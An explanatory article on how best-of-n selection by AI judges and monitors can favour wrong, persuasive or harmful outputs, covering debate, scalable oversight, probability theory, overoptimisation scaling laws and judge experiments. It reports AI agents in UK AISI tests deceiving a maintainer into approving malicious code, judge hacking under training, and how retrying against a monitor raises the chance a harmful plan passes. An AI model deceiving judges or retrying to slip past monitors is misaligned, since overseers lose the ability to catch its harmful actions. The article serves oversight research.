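# Search against AI judges and monitors: when selecting by score favours persuasion or evasion

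## How judges and monitors choose between outputs, and why the choice can go wrong

People often have an AI model attempt the same task many times and keep one attempt, often chosen by a second model. Suppose a programmer needs code that merges two customer databases. A coding model writes twenty versions, and a second model scores each for how likely it is to be correct and selects the one with the highest score. The second model is a *judge*, though a person can also be a judge. Generating n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score is called *best-of-n*, and here n is twenty. The *ground truth* is whether the selected program merges the databases without losing any customer records. Somebody has to establish this without relying on the judge, for instance by running the program on data with a known result.

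Using an AI judge to compare outputs is now an ordinary product feature. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, added a judge in version 2.2. When a user sets several agents to work on one problem, the judge waits for all of them to finish, examines the solutions and the surrounding code, then recommends one and explains why. Version 3 has a command, /best-of-n, that gives the same task to several models at once. A parent agent comments on the results, but the user makes the final choice.

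The score can also come from a majority vote among the answers, or from a reward model, which is trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. Selecting by score is appealing partly because it doesn't require retraining the model that writes the answers, as *Best-of-Evidence* (2026) explains. OpenHands' *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* reports that using a critic model trained to choose among attempts raised the success rate on a standard set of software-repair tasks from 60.6% with one attempt to 66.4% with five.

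A *monitor* scores outputs or actions for signs of misbehaviour. In the usual arrangement one frontier AI agent watches another, reading both its actions and the text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Selection comes in when the watched system gets several tries. If an agent drafts twenty plans and the operator runs the one with the lowest suspicion score, or if the agent simply tries again whenever the monitor blocks it, the plan that goes ahead is one that looks innocent to the monitor. Usually it is innocent. A *false acceptance* happens when it isn't: the monitor passes a harmful output or, in the judge's case, the judge approves a wrong one. (A monitor that flags an innocent output has raised a *false alarm*.)

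### Why AI systems do the judging

Some tasks come with an automatic check, such as a proof checker for formal mathematics, but many do not. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call such tasks fuzzy in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge's scores serve as the training reward.) They point out that even coding is partly fuzzy, since a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. They add that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, which people cannot assess quickly. Monitoring involves the same problem of volume. IT Brief Australia reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had covered tens of millions of runs in five months.

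A judge may be less capable than the system whose work it scores, which is a greater difficulty than the quantity of work. *Scalable oversight* is the search for methods that still work in that situation. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, frame the question as whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes two projects within scalable oversight. One aims to train a model so that honesty is its best policy, and the other aims to catch a model's false statements while people are using it.

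Researchers in this field rely heavily on two set-ups. In *consultancy*, one model, the consultant, argues for a single answer without an opponent, and the judge may ask it questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had a large language model (LLM) argue for the right answer in half the runs and the wrong answer in the rest, to imitate a worst case in which human raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also studied *open consultancy*, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway.

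*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through *debate*, in which two models argue against each other before a judge. The models may defend rival answers, or a *proposer* may offer its own solution while a *critic* attacks it. Best-of-n works on arguments as it does on programs. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes sampling several arguments for a debater and keeping the one that most sways an artificial judge. There is an argument that this procedure is likely to cause problems.

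### The argument in five premises

1. The score is an imperfect stand-in for ground truth.
2. Some of the errors in the score are systematic, meaning that they recur on outputs with some shared feature.
3. The model sometimes produces outputs that exploit those errors.
4. The more outputs a search draws, the more likely it is that such an output wins.
5. So beyond some point, more search makes the chosen output worse.

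The type of imperfection in a score matters a great deal. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 512 school-level maths questions and 32 answers to each from a small language model, about 21% of them correct. A perfect checker choosing among the 32 got 77% of the questions right; the other questions had no correct answer in the pool. Flipping a tenth of the checker's verdicts reduced this to 53%, and flipping half reduced it to 21%, the same as choosing at random. A checker that looked only at an answer's format also got 21%, even though it can measure format reliably.

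None of these bad checkers did noticeably worse than picking at random. Errors that fall on right and wrong outputs alike do little more than reduce the benefit of selection. Selection becomes harmful when the errors favour a particular kind of wrong output, so the argument depends on systematic errors.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of maths problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so a second judge will often repeat the first one's mistake.

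In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, a search algorithm concentrated on errors of this kind. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels in total. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. When the classifier was given six random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly loosely over the digits. When the search algorithm chose the pixels, the successful lies were mostly 8s and 9s, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect that the rules caused this. Debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit's strokes, so the honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

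The next two premises concern what the model writes, since best-of-n can only pick from that. Suppose the judge in the database example overrates programs that silently ignore every error, because such programs never crash, and suppose one program in a thousand does this. Twenty draws will include at least one such program about 2% of the time, and a thousand draws will include one about 63% of the time. A programmer who raises n to be more careful therefore also raises the chance that the judge will see a program it overrates.

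The last line of the argument doesn't follow from the four lines above it alone. If correct programs score as high as the error-swallowing ones, the system may well pick a correct one. Iyengar shows that when a system keeps the top scorer, its accuracy at large n depends on what share of the outputs at the top of the score range are correct. If that share is lower than the share slightly further down, accuracy eventually falls as n grows. Otherwise, extra search stops helping.

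Accuracy often levels off as candidates are added. In data that Iyengar analyses, the accuracy of a majority vote over one model's answers to maths problems stayed near 43%, while the chance that at least one answer was correct rose to 98%. Accuracy can also fall. Trae, which makes an AI coding tool, reported that one method of selecting among candidate patches did worse with eight or nine candidates than with three or four. This was a vendor's test of a single method, and it does not by itself show that any patch exploited the selection method.

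### Selection without intent

The argument that outputs can mislead the judge doesn't depend on the model lying.

Some AI models have behaved in ways that are hard to describe as anything but deliberate deception. In cyber tests that AISI ran in 2026, AI agents tried to persuade an open-source maintainer to approve malicious code, though nobody had told them to deceive. The maintainer refused. AISI, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), described the deception as goal-directed and a by-product of pursuing the task. AISI is still unsure how far the agents believed the situation was fictional, which shows how hard it is to establish intent even with the full record.

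Training that rewards deception is a separate matter. Each training step makes high-scoring kinds of output more frequent, so if convincing falsehoods score well, the model will produce more of them, whatever its initial behaviour. This is called *judge hacking* when the score rises because of the judge's errors while real quality stalls or falls. Brown-Cohen and Kenton saw it in every set-up where they trained a single model on an AI judge's reward.

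Selection doesn't change the model. The coding model may have made twenty sincere attempts, three of them with bugs. One of those three may look clean and have a bug that the judge overlooks, so the judge picks it. A bug can therefore get past the judge without the model having planned it, just as birds that eat the moths they can see leave behind the ones they can't.

The distinction matters for both remedies and evidence. Making the coding model more honest would do little about the overlooked bug, while a better judge or a smaller n might help. A best-of-n experiment selects outputs separately for each question, so it cannot reveal a trick that a model learns on one question and carries over to the next. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that uses best-of-n as a substitute for debate training that needs less compute, lists this among the limits of its method. The three can also feed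 one another. A model that intends to deceive will produce more misleading outputs that could be selected, and a developer who trains on the outputs chosen by best-of-n turns a selection effect into a training effect.

### The counter-claim: truth is easier to defend

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the assumption that persuasiveness favours truth, though so far it has looked like a source of error. Their central claim is that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, the most persuasive argument available is normally a true one, so a search for persuasive arguments is also a search for truth.

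Their example of counting primes shows how this could work. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some enormous limit, a count the judge could not do. She also states how many fall in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. Bob can therefore expose a false total, but has nothing to attack if the total is true.

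The general version comes from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing time who checks one model's answers can handle problems in the class NP, roughly those whose solutions are quick to verify. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can handle problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. Irving and colleagues hope that training would settle into an equilibrium, where neither debater could gain by changing strategy, and that both would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Neither debater has to lie, since both may argue for the same answer.

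Despite the cluster of lies on 8 and 9, the honest side had an advantage in the digit game, even against an opponent that searched hard for the judge's weak spots. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time on six random pixels and 88.9% on six pixels from a debate. Kenton and colleagues found that with language models, too, it is often easier to argue for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

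However, the counter-claim applies only to lies that meet an opponent. Plain best-of-n with a lone judge has no opponent, and neither does consultancy, so one would have to hope that truth is more persuasive even without rebuttal. Irving and colleagues worry that even in debate, a false opening statement might survive any rebuttal because of belief bias, the human tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is already familiar. A debater might also give a false argument with a flaw that neither side can locate in practice. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study with human debaters, leaves the question of whether such obfuscated arguments cause problems to later work on harder questions.

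Another weakness of the original theory was that it allowed the honest debater exponentially long computations, which no real system could finish. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial (roughly, feasible) number of steps, even against a dishonest side with exponentially many. This fixes the mathematical problem, but human judges are not polynomial-time algorithms. Holland and colleagues also point out that a correct verdict doesn't determine which true things the judge hears. A debater can win honestly and still choose and frame its facts to push the judge towards some other belief.

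### What evidence bears on the dispute

Irving and colleagues call their central claim empirical, to be tested in each setting, and the same goes for the five premises. The most direct test is to hold a judge fixed, draw more and more outputs on tasks with known answers, and plot the judge's score alongside accuracy. If the argument is right about that judge, the score will keep rising after accuracy has stopped improving.

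Debate experiments mostly ask whether judges reach better verdicts as debaters become more persuasive. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that they do in one set-up. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports improvement only for judges above a certain level of capability.

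All of these measure *judge accuracy*, how often the verdict matches the ground truth. Arcadia Alignment argues for tracking *proposer accuracy* instead, how often the solution finally selected is correct. The two can differ widely. A judge might be right about 95% of all programs, yet choosing the program it scores highest could still produce a wrong one most of the time, because the search favours the 5% it misjudges.

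*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly a process favours high-scoring outputs, and training runs apply the most of it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that enough pressure will expose the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the process counteracts this.

Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, because experimenters need them to measure ground truth, but the case for AI judges rests largely on tasks without such answers. Arcadia Alignment defends starting with checkable tasks, arguing that a method that fails on them will almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. However, success on checkable tasks doesn't show that a method will work on fuzzy ones. Arcadia itself worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. Bowman has a related doubt about human judges, which is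 that there may be topics or types of argument on which people keep making the same mistake however often they are corrected. In 2023 he thought that this question fell between established scientific fields and that nobody had good evidence on how much to worry.

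## What probability theory says about picking the highest-scoring output

Whether a longer search helps on a given task depends on how often the model writes a correct output and how the judge's scores are distributed among correct and wrong outputs. If the outputs are also independent, these two facts are enough to calculate the probability that the highest-scoring of n outputs is correct, for any n.

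### A judge that only accepts or rejects

Suppose the judge in the database example gives no scores and simply accepts or rejects each program. The programmer picks one of the accepted programs at random. If the judge rejects all of them, the programmer has nothing to run, which counts as a failure. Let s be the chance that the judge accepts a program, and a the chance that a program is correct and the judge accepts it. Iyengar proves that the programmer ends up with a correct program with probability

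(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^n).

The proof uses the fact that picking at random among the accepted programs is the same as shuffling all n and taking the first one the judge accepts. The first program in the shuffled order is both accepted and correct with probability a. The second is considered only if the judge rejects the first, so it contributes (1 − s)a. The third contributes (1 − s)²a, and adding all n terms gives (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ). The factor 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ is the probability that the judge accepts at least one program. The factor a/s is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and it does not depend on n.

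Suppose 30% of the programs are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then a is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, s is 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and a/s is about 79%. With one program the success rate is 27%, a little worse than with no judge, because the judge rejects a tenth of the correct programs. The rate is 45% with two programs, 69% with five, 78% with ten and 79% with a thousand. It rises with n but never exceeds a/s.

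The formula applies to one task at a time, and using averages over many tasks makes its results too optimistic. With the same judge, a task that the model gets right 5% of the time has a ceiling of 32%, and a task that it gets right 55% of the time has a ceiling of 92%. The average ceiling is 62%, although the model's average success rate is still 30%. Uneven difficulty also makes the chance of getting at least one correct answer rise more slowly with extra tries. In maths data that Iyengar analyses, a model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

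### Random and systematic errors

Here, an error is random if it has nothing to do with the output. The judge misreads one program in ten, and on a second reading it would misread a different tenth, so asking again helps. If the judge above gives three independent verdicts on each program and the majority decides, it accepts 97% of the correct programs and 3% of the wrong ones, and the ceiling rises from 79% to 94%.

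A systematic error recurs on every reading. If the wrong programs that the judge accepts are the ones that silently ignore errors, three readings produce the same verdict and the ceiling stays at 79%. Voting can even lower the ceiling. Iyengar constructs a case in which 40% of the answers are correct, and the judge always accepts nine-tenths of these and always rejects the other tenth. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible enough that the judge accepts them three times out of four, and it almost never accepts the others. One reading gives a ceiling of 56%. A majority vote over very many readings lowers it to 50%, because the plausible wrong answers are then accepted almost every time.

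Under this rule, errors in yes-or-no verdicts limit what the search can gain, at worst severely, but neither kind of error makes success less likely as n rises. A wrongly accepted program has the same chance of selection as any other accepted program, and drawing more programs increases the number accepted without changing the proportion wrongly accepted.

This conclusion depends on counting "nothing accepted" as a failure, which is sensible for a programmer who needs a program but not for a monitor, since a blocked plan does no harm. For a monitor, "wrong" means harmful and "accepts" means lets through, so the relevant measure is how often a harmful plan runs. Retrying increases this even if the monitor's errors are completely random. With the same numbers, a harmful plan runs 7% of the time with a single attempt, rising towards 21% if the system keeps trying until something passes. An agent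 that writes only harmful plans has a 65% chance of getting one past this monitor within ten attempts.

### When the judge gives scores

Most selection systems keep the output with the highest score, and here the arithmetic changes. Sort the scores into bands from lowest to highest. For each band, work out the share of the model's outputs that fall in it or below it, and call this R. The chance that all n outputs land in a given band or lower is R^n. Subtracting the same quantity for the next band down leaves the chance that this band is the highest one with anything in it. The system then picks from that band, and it succeeds as often as outputs in that band are correct. Iyengar's formula adds this up over all the bands:

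success = sum over bands of (R_band^n − R_band below^n) × (share of the band that is correct).

As n grows, at least one output will almost certainly land in the top band, so every term but the last approaches zero. The success rate therefore approaches the share of correct outputs in that band, regardless of the shares in lower bands.

That limit is low for some judges, such as one that sorts outputs into three score bands as follows. The model is again right 30% of the time. The top band holds 1.2% of all outputs (0.2% correct and 1% wrong), so one in six of them is correct. The middle band holds 30% (25% correct and 5% wrong), so five in six are correct. The low band holds the remaining 68.8% (4.8% correct and 64% wrong). The table compares this judge with the accept-or-reject judge.

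| Outputs drawn (n) | Success, accept-or-reject judge | Chance that the top band contains an output | Success, scoring judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1% | 30% |
| 5 | 69% | 6% | 68% |
| 10 | 78% | 11% | 74% |
| 50 | 79% | 45% | 53% |
| 100 | 79% | 70% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 79% | nearly 100% | 17% |

For the first ten draws, selecting by the judge's score helps. The selected output moves from the low band to the middle one, where most outputs are correct, and usually no draw lands in the top band. After that, each extra draw mostly adds to the chance of hitting the top band. From 134 draws onwards, the programmer would do better to take the model's first attempt.

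On average, this judge is quite good. Given one correct and one wrong program, it scores the correct one higher 87% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 90% for the accept-or-reject judge. Merging its top and middle bands would raise this accuracy by little more than half a percentage point, to about 88%, but would raise the limit for large n from 17% to 81%. Testing the judge on ordinary outputs would therefore barely reveal the fault that makes the limit so low.

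### What makes success turn down

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. If everything the model might write is ranked by the judge's score, the quality curve shows the true quality at each rank. Best-of-n picks from roughly the top 1/n of that ranking. The paper proves that the curve of success against n can have no more turns than the quality curve. If quality never falls as the score rises, success never falls as n grows. If quality rises and then drops, as in the three bands, success has at most one peak, and the right place to stop is the first n at which success stops improving.

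Such a fault can escape notice when n is small. If it affects only the top thousandth of the ranking, it can change the success rate at n = 10 by no more than one percentage point, but it becomes important when n reaches the hundreds. A success rate that is still rising at the largest n tested is therefore not guaranteed to keep rising at larger n.

According to the argument against heavy search, more draws make an exploiting output more likely to win. This is true in both worked examples, though to very different degrees. Under the accept-or-reject judge, a wrong program wins 7% of the time with one draw and at most 21% of the time with any number. Under the scoring judge, a wrong program from the top band wins 1% of the time with one draw and 83% in the limit. The increase is larger under the scoring judge because the outputs that fool it outrank the good ones, rather than tying with them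 as they do under the accept-or-reject judge.

More search eventually makes the chosen output worse only if correct outputs make up a smaller share of outputs at the very top of the score range than a little further down. No theorem establishes whether a real judge meets this condition, so people have to measure it.

### Noisy scores and their tails

The rule that random errors are harmless also fails for graded scores. Suppose each score is the output's true quality plus a random error unrelated to that quality, and that true quality has a maximum. Gui and colleagues show that the result at large n depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

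An output with an extremely high score may be excellent, or the judge may have made an enormous error in its favour. If errors follow the normal (Gaussian) distribution, enormous errors are so much rarer than large ones that high quality is the better explanation, and the winner's quality keeps rising towards the best possible. Under the Laplace distribution, each extra point of error makes an error less likely by the same factor, so a high score favours good outputs by only a fixed amount and the winner's quality levels off. If the errors are *heavy-tailed*, an enormous error is only slightly less likely than a large one. The highest scores then carry almost no information about quality, and the winner is no better on average than a single random draw.

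So purely random errors can make picking the highest scorer from a hundred draws worse than picking it from ten. They can't make it worse than taking a single random draw, because when errors are unrelated to quality, higher quality can only raise an output's chance of winning. It can be worse than a single draw only if the errors are distributed differently for good and bad outputs, as in the three-band example.

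That difference can be surprisingly innocent. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest score among the correct outputs and the highest among the wrong ones. Let both sets of scores be normally distributed, with the correct outputs scoring higher on average and the wrong ones more widely spread. With few draws the averages decide and search helps. With many draws the spread decides, the wrong outputs produce the highest scores, and success falls towards zero. The wrong side catches up at roughly

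n = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) ).

Suppose correct outputs score one point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If the wrong outputs have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossing comes at about 7 draws. At 1.25 it comes at about 3,000, and at 1.1 at a 22-digit number, far too many to draw in practice. A developer would therefore need to know both spreads very precisely to predict the danger point, and even then the formula is only a rough guide to where the peak lies.

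Yano and colleagues point out that going from one draw to two helps if a random correct output outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, while the limit as draws increase depends on which group has the higher extreme scores. An initial rise or fall in the success rate can therefore lead to either a high or a low limit, and the rate can dip first and recover later. With normally distributed scores, the limit is complete success or complete failure unless the two groups have identical distributions. If the judge scores in a few coarse bands, the limit can be anywhere in between.

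Gui and colleagues reach a similar result for quality on a continuous scale. If the judge's errors are normally distributed but largest on the worst outputs, best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations, success fell as n grew even though the scores ranked pairs of outputs correctly 83% of the time. This can happen without bias if the judge scores bad code correctly on average but less consistently than good code, which seems a natural way for a judge to behave.

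Their simulations also show that heavy-tailed errors can take many draws to reduce success. With the heaviest-tailed errors they tried, success peaked and fell within 512 draws, however closely the scores tracked quality overall. With much milder heavy tails, success was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

### How far best-of-n moves from the original model

Researchers want a common scale for optimisation pressure, so that they can compare a search over ten outputs with one over ten thousand, or with a training run. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. For each selected output, take the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under selection than under the original model, then average. For best-of-n the standard formula, in natural logarithms, is

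log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each possible output has a rank u between 0 and 1 by score, and a single draw is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n draws has rank u with density n × u^(n−1), since the other n − 1 draws must all rank lower. The winner's average log u is −1/n, so the average logarithm of that density is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is 1.4 for ten draws, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand, so each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds at most about 2.3.

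The derivation assumes that scores never tie and that no single output is likely enough to turn up repeatedly. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that without those assumptions the formula is only an upper limit. The actual distance from the original model can be much smaller. The accept-or-reject judge above accepts 34% of programs, so no amount of searching can take the programmer further from the original model than log(1/0.34), about 1.1. As the search grows, the formula's value increases without limit, while the actual distance and the success rate level off.

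The derivation also implies that the density never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as it was, a limit that training does not have. If the model writes an exploit once in a million attempts, that exploit will win on average at most one in a thousand searches of a thousand outputs each, however highly the judge scores it.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

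Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements on this scale in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of outputs. Then they selected outputs by proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

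The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve that fitted was

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL distance, α gives the initial rate of improvement and β the strength of the bend. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this shape after looking at searches of up to 1,000 outputs and then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, so the curve made a real prediction. Larger proxies had a smaller β and bent later. For reinforcement learning they fitted a slightly different curve, d × (α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the same form describes training methods with no separate reward model.

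Gao and colleagues also found that a larger model writing the outputs gained less from the search, since it started from a better position. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. Reinforcement learning covered far more KL distance than best-of-n for a comparable effect. They concluded that KL distance is a poor way to compare methods, because a model can change a lot in ways that don't affect the reward, or only slightly in ways that matter.

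Gao and colleagues also asked why the gold score fell. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, because part of the gain in proxy score would be noise. With equal amounts of variation in quality and noise, the gold score would rise half as fast, but it would keep rising. The fall therefore needed another cause, and they suspected that heavy selection reaches outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, a proxy might keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. That is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not isolate it. Gao and colleagues allowed that a different kind of noise could also explain the fall, and Yano and colleagues show that normal noise with unequal spreads would be enough.

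These curves come from models of the GPT-3 generation. Gao and colleagues thought those models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might break down for models that could. The gold model is also only a stand-in for what people want, so the experiment cannot detect losses that arise where the two differ.

Earlier work had found that more training data for the proxy helps, but had not found a neat rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL distance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, whichever is smaller. Increasing the KL distance beyond that logarithm brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and searches of up to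 8,192 outputs, raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The best gain at each data size followed the predicted curve closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. Gains grow slowly with data under either curve, and in the idealised formula that 500-fold increase supports only about 40% more improvement.

### Heavy tails and worst cases

Developers who train against a reward model often subtract a penalty for KL distance to keep the model where the reward is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail completely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. A model could make its average score arbitrarily high by occasionally producing outputs that the reward model vastly overrates. For example, if one output in ten thousand scores ten million, the average rises by a thousand, while the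 KL distance stays close to zero and the outputs are no better than before. But if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, and quality has no upper bound, loosening the penalty lets quality grow without limit.

Best-of-n largely avoids the extreme version of this problem, because it can make any output at most n times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, the winning score grows no faster than a power of log n. This rules out runaway scores, but the winner can still be of ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, keeping only outputs above an ever higher score leads to ordinary quality.

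Kwa and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and found that the scores were close to normally distributed. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that the reward model's errors are light-tailed, and thought it unlikely that the errors were unrelated to quality. We can also learn little from 16,000 texts about searches over far more outputs. Heavy tails are hardly a concern for a judge that marks out of ten, because it can't give extreme scores. Such a judge can still have the three-band fault, where most of the answers it gives full marks are wrong.

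Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, instead bound the worst case without assuming anything about the shape of the judge's errors. They assume only that the judge's average squared error, ε², is small on the model's ordinary outputs. Their bound on the shortfall from a good comparison model has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain something good. The other grows as √(n × ε²), because selection can make the outputs with the worst errors n times as common. With a typical error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the growing part is 0.1 at a hundred draws and 1 at ten thousand, where the bound guarantees nothing. They construct cases in which best-of-n does this badly, and use them to argue for algorithms that penalise uncertain scores.

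Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, think that measuring the judge's squared error is too harsh on best-of-n. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the winner, so squared error is an odd way to grade a judge whose only task is ranking. They instead measure how often the judge ranks a pair of outputs wrongly, and define success as how often the chosen output beats an ordinary one. By that standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does as well as any method can. Too large an n still leads to judge hacking in their analysis, so the two papers agree that n can be too large but differ over how well best-of-n performs at the best n.

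## Experiments in which one AI judge picks from many answers

When an AI judge picks one answer from many, it can fall short in two ways. It may choose better answers than a random pick would, yet miss most of the improvement on offer. Or its choices may get worse as the number of answers grows, which is what the argument against heavy search predicts. The two are easy to confuse, because in both cases a system that had a correct answer in its pool hands in a wrong one. Most experiments with a single judge and no opponent have found missed improvement. (Accuracy does fall with more search in some debate experiments on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.)

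### Correct answers left in the pool

Iyengar used 10,000 answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to each of 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The pool contained a correct answer for 98% of the problems, but majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. This is a case of missed improvement, since extra answers stopped helping the vote but did not harm it.

Another way of selecting can recover much more. Iyengar tested Weaver, which combines many weak judges into one score, on the 500 problems of MATH-500, with a hundred answers to each from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 4 to 64 candidates, the answer with the highest Weaver score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random pick among the answers that AI judges accepted. The order reversed on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Weaver got about 43% and selecting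 by a single AI judge verdict on each answer got 46–49%. Success on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to success on another.

A judge can also lower the success rate by rejecting correct answers. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, an AI agent's patches fixed the problem 32.5% of the time. When Iyengar discarded every patch that an AI judge rated less than 50% likely to be correct, the success rate with one attempt fell to 25.1%, because nothing replaced the correct patches that were rejected. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch worked better than any minimum score tested. The loss comes from having too few attempts, so it is not evidence against heavy search.

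### Good agreement, poor choices

Developers usually check a judge by measuring how well its scores agree with reference ratings over a large set of outputs. Suppose a judge gives 85 to every answer to an easy question and 25 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores will track quality closely across the two questions, but best-of-n with this judge will pick at random because all the answers to a given question have the same score.

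*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a milder version of this in practice. The test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100. A quality score supplied with the data served as ground truth, though it only approximates what people want.

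Picking the answer that GPT-5 scored highest gave only 21% of the improvement over a random pick that a perfect pick would have given. GPT-5 found the best of the four answers 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick. Yet over all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which a developer might well find acceptable.

Most of the agreement between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and these differences accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave two answers to the same prompt an identical score two-thirds of the time, and the system broke these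 ties at random.

Test sets that include obviously bad answers hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 67%, but GPT-5 was no better at telling the reasonable answers apart.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly may help. On 7,000 pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 which was better raised the share of the possible improvement it achieved from 21% to 61%. With four answers, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately. GPT-4.1-mini got 12% by comparing and 26% by scoring, and GPT-5 got 69% and 80%. These four-answer tests are too weak to show which method is better, because they covered only 100 and 40 prompts respectively, and GPT-5's 80% is far from its 21% in the main test.

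Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 prompts. GPT-5.2 achieved 69% of the possible improvement and Llama-3.3-70B 19%, with the other three in between. All five chose better than chance but missed some of the possible improvement. The main tests always used four candidates, so they can't show whether choosing from more candidates would have made the choices worse.

Judges may struggle more with longer work. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied research agents, which look for sources online and write long reports from them. They had a language model plant one flaw in a copy of an agent's work, such as an invented finding or a citation that doesn't support its claim. Human annotators confirmed that the copy had the flaw and the original did not. Then 14 AI judges scored both versions. The best judge for each kind of flaw scored the original higher in 46% of pairs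 when the flaw was in the agent's reasoning, 55% when it was in the use of tools, and 48% when it was in the final report.

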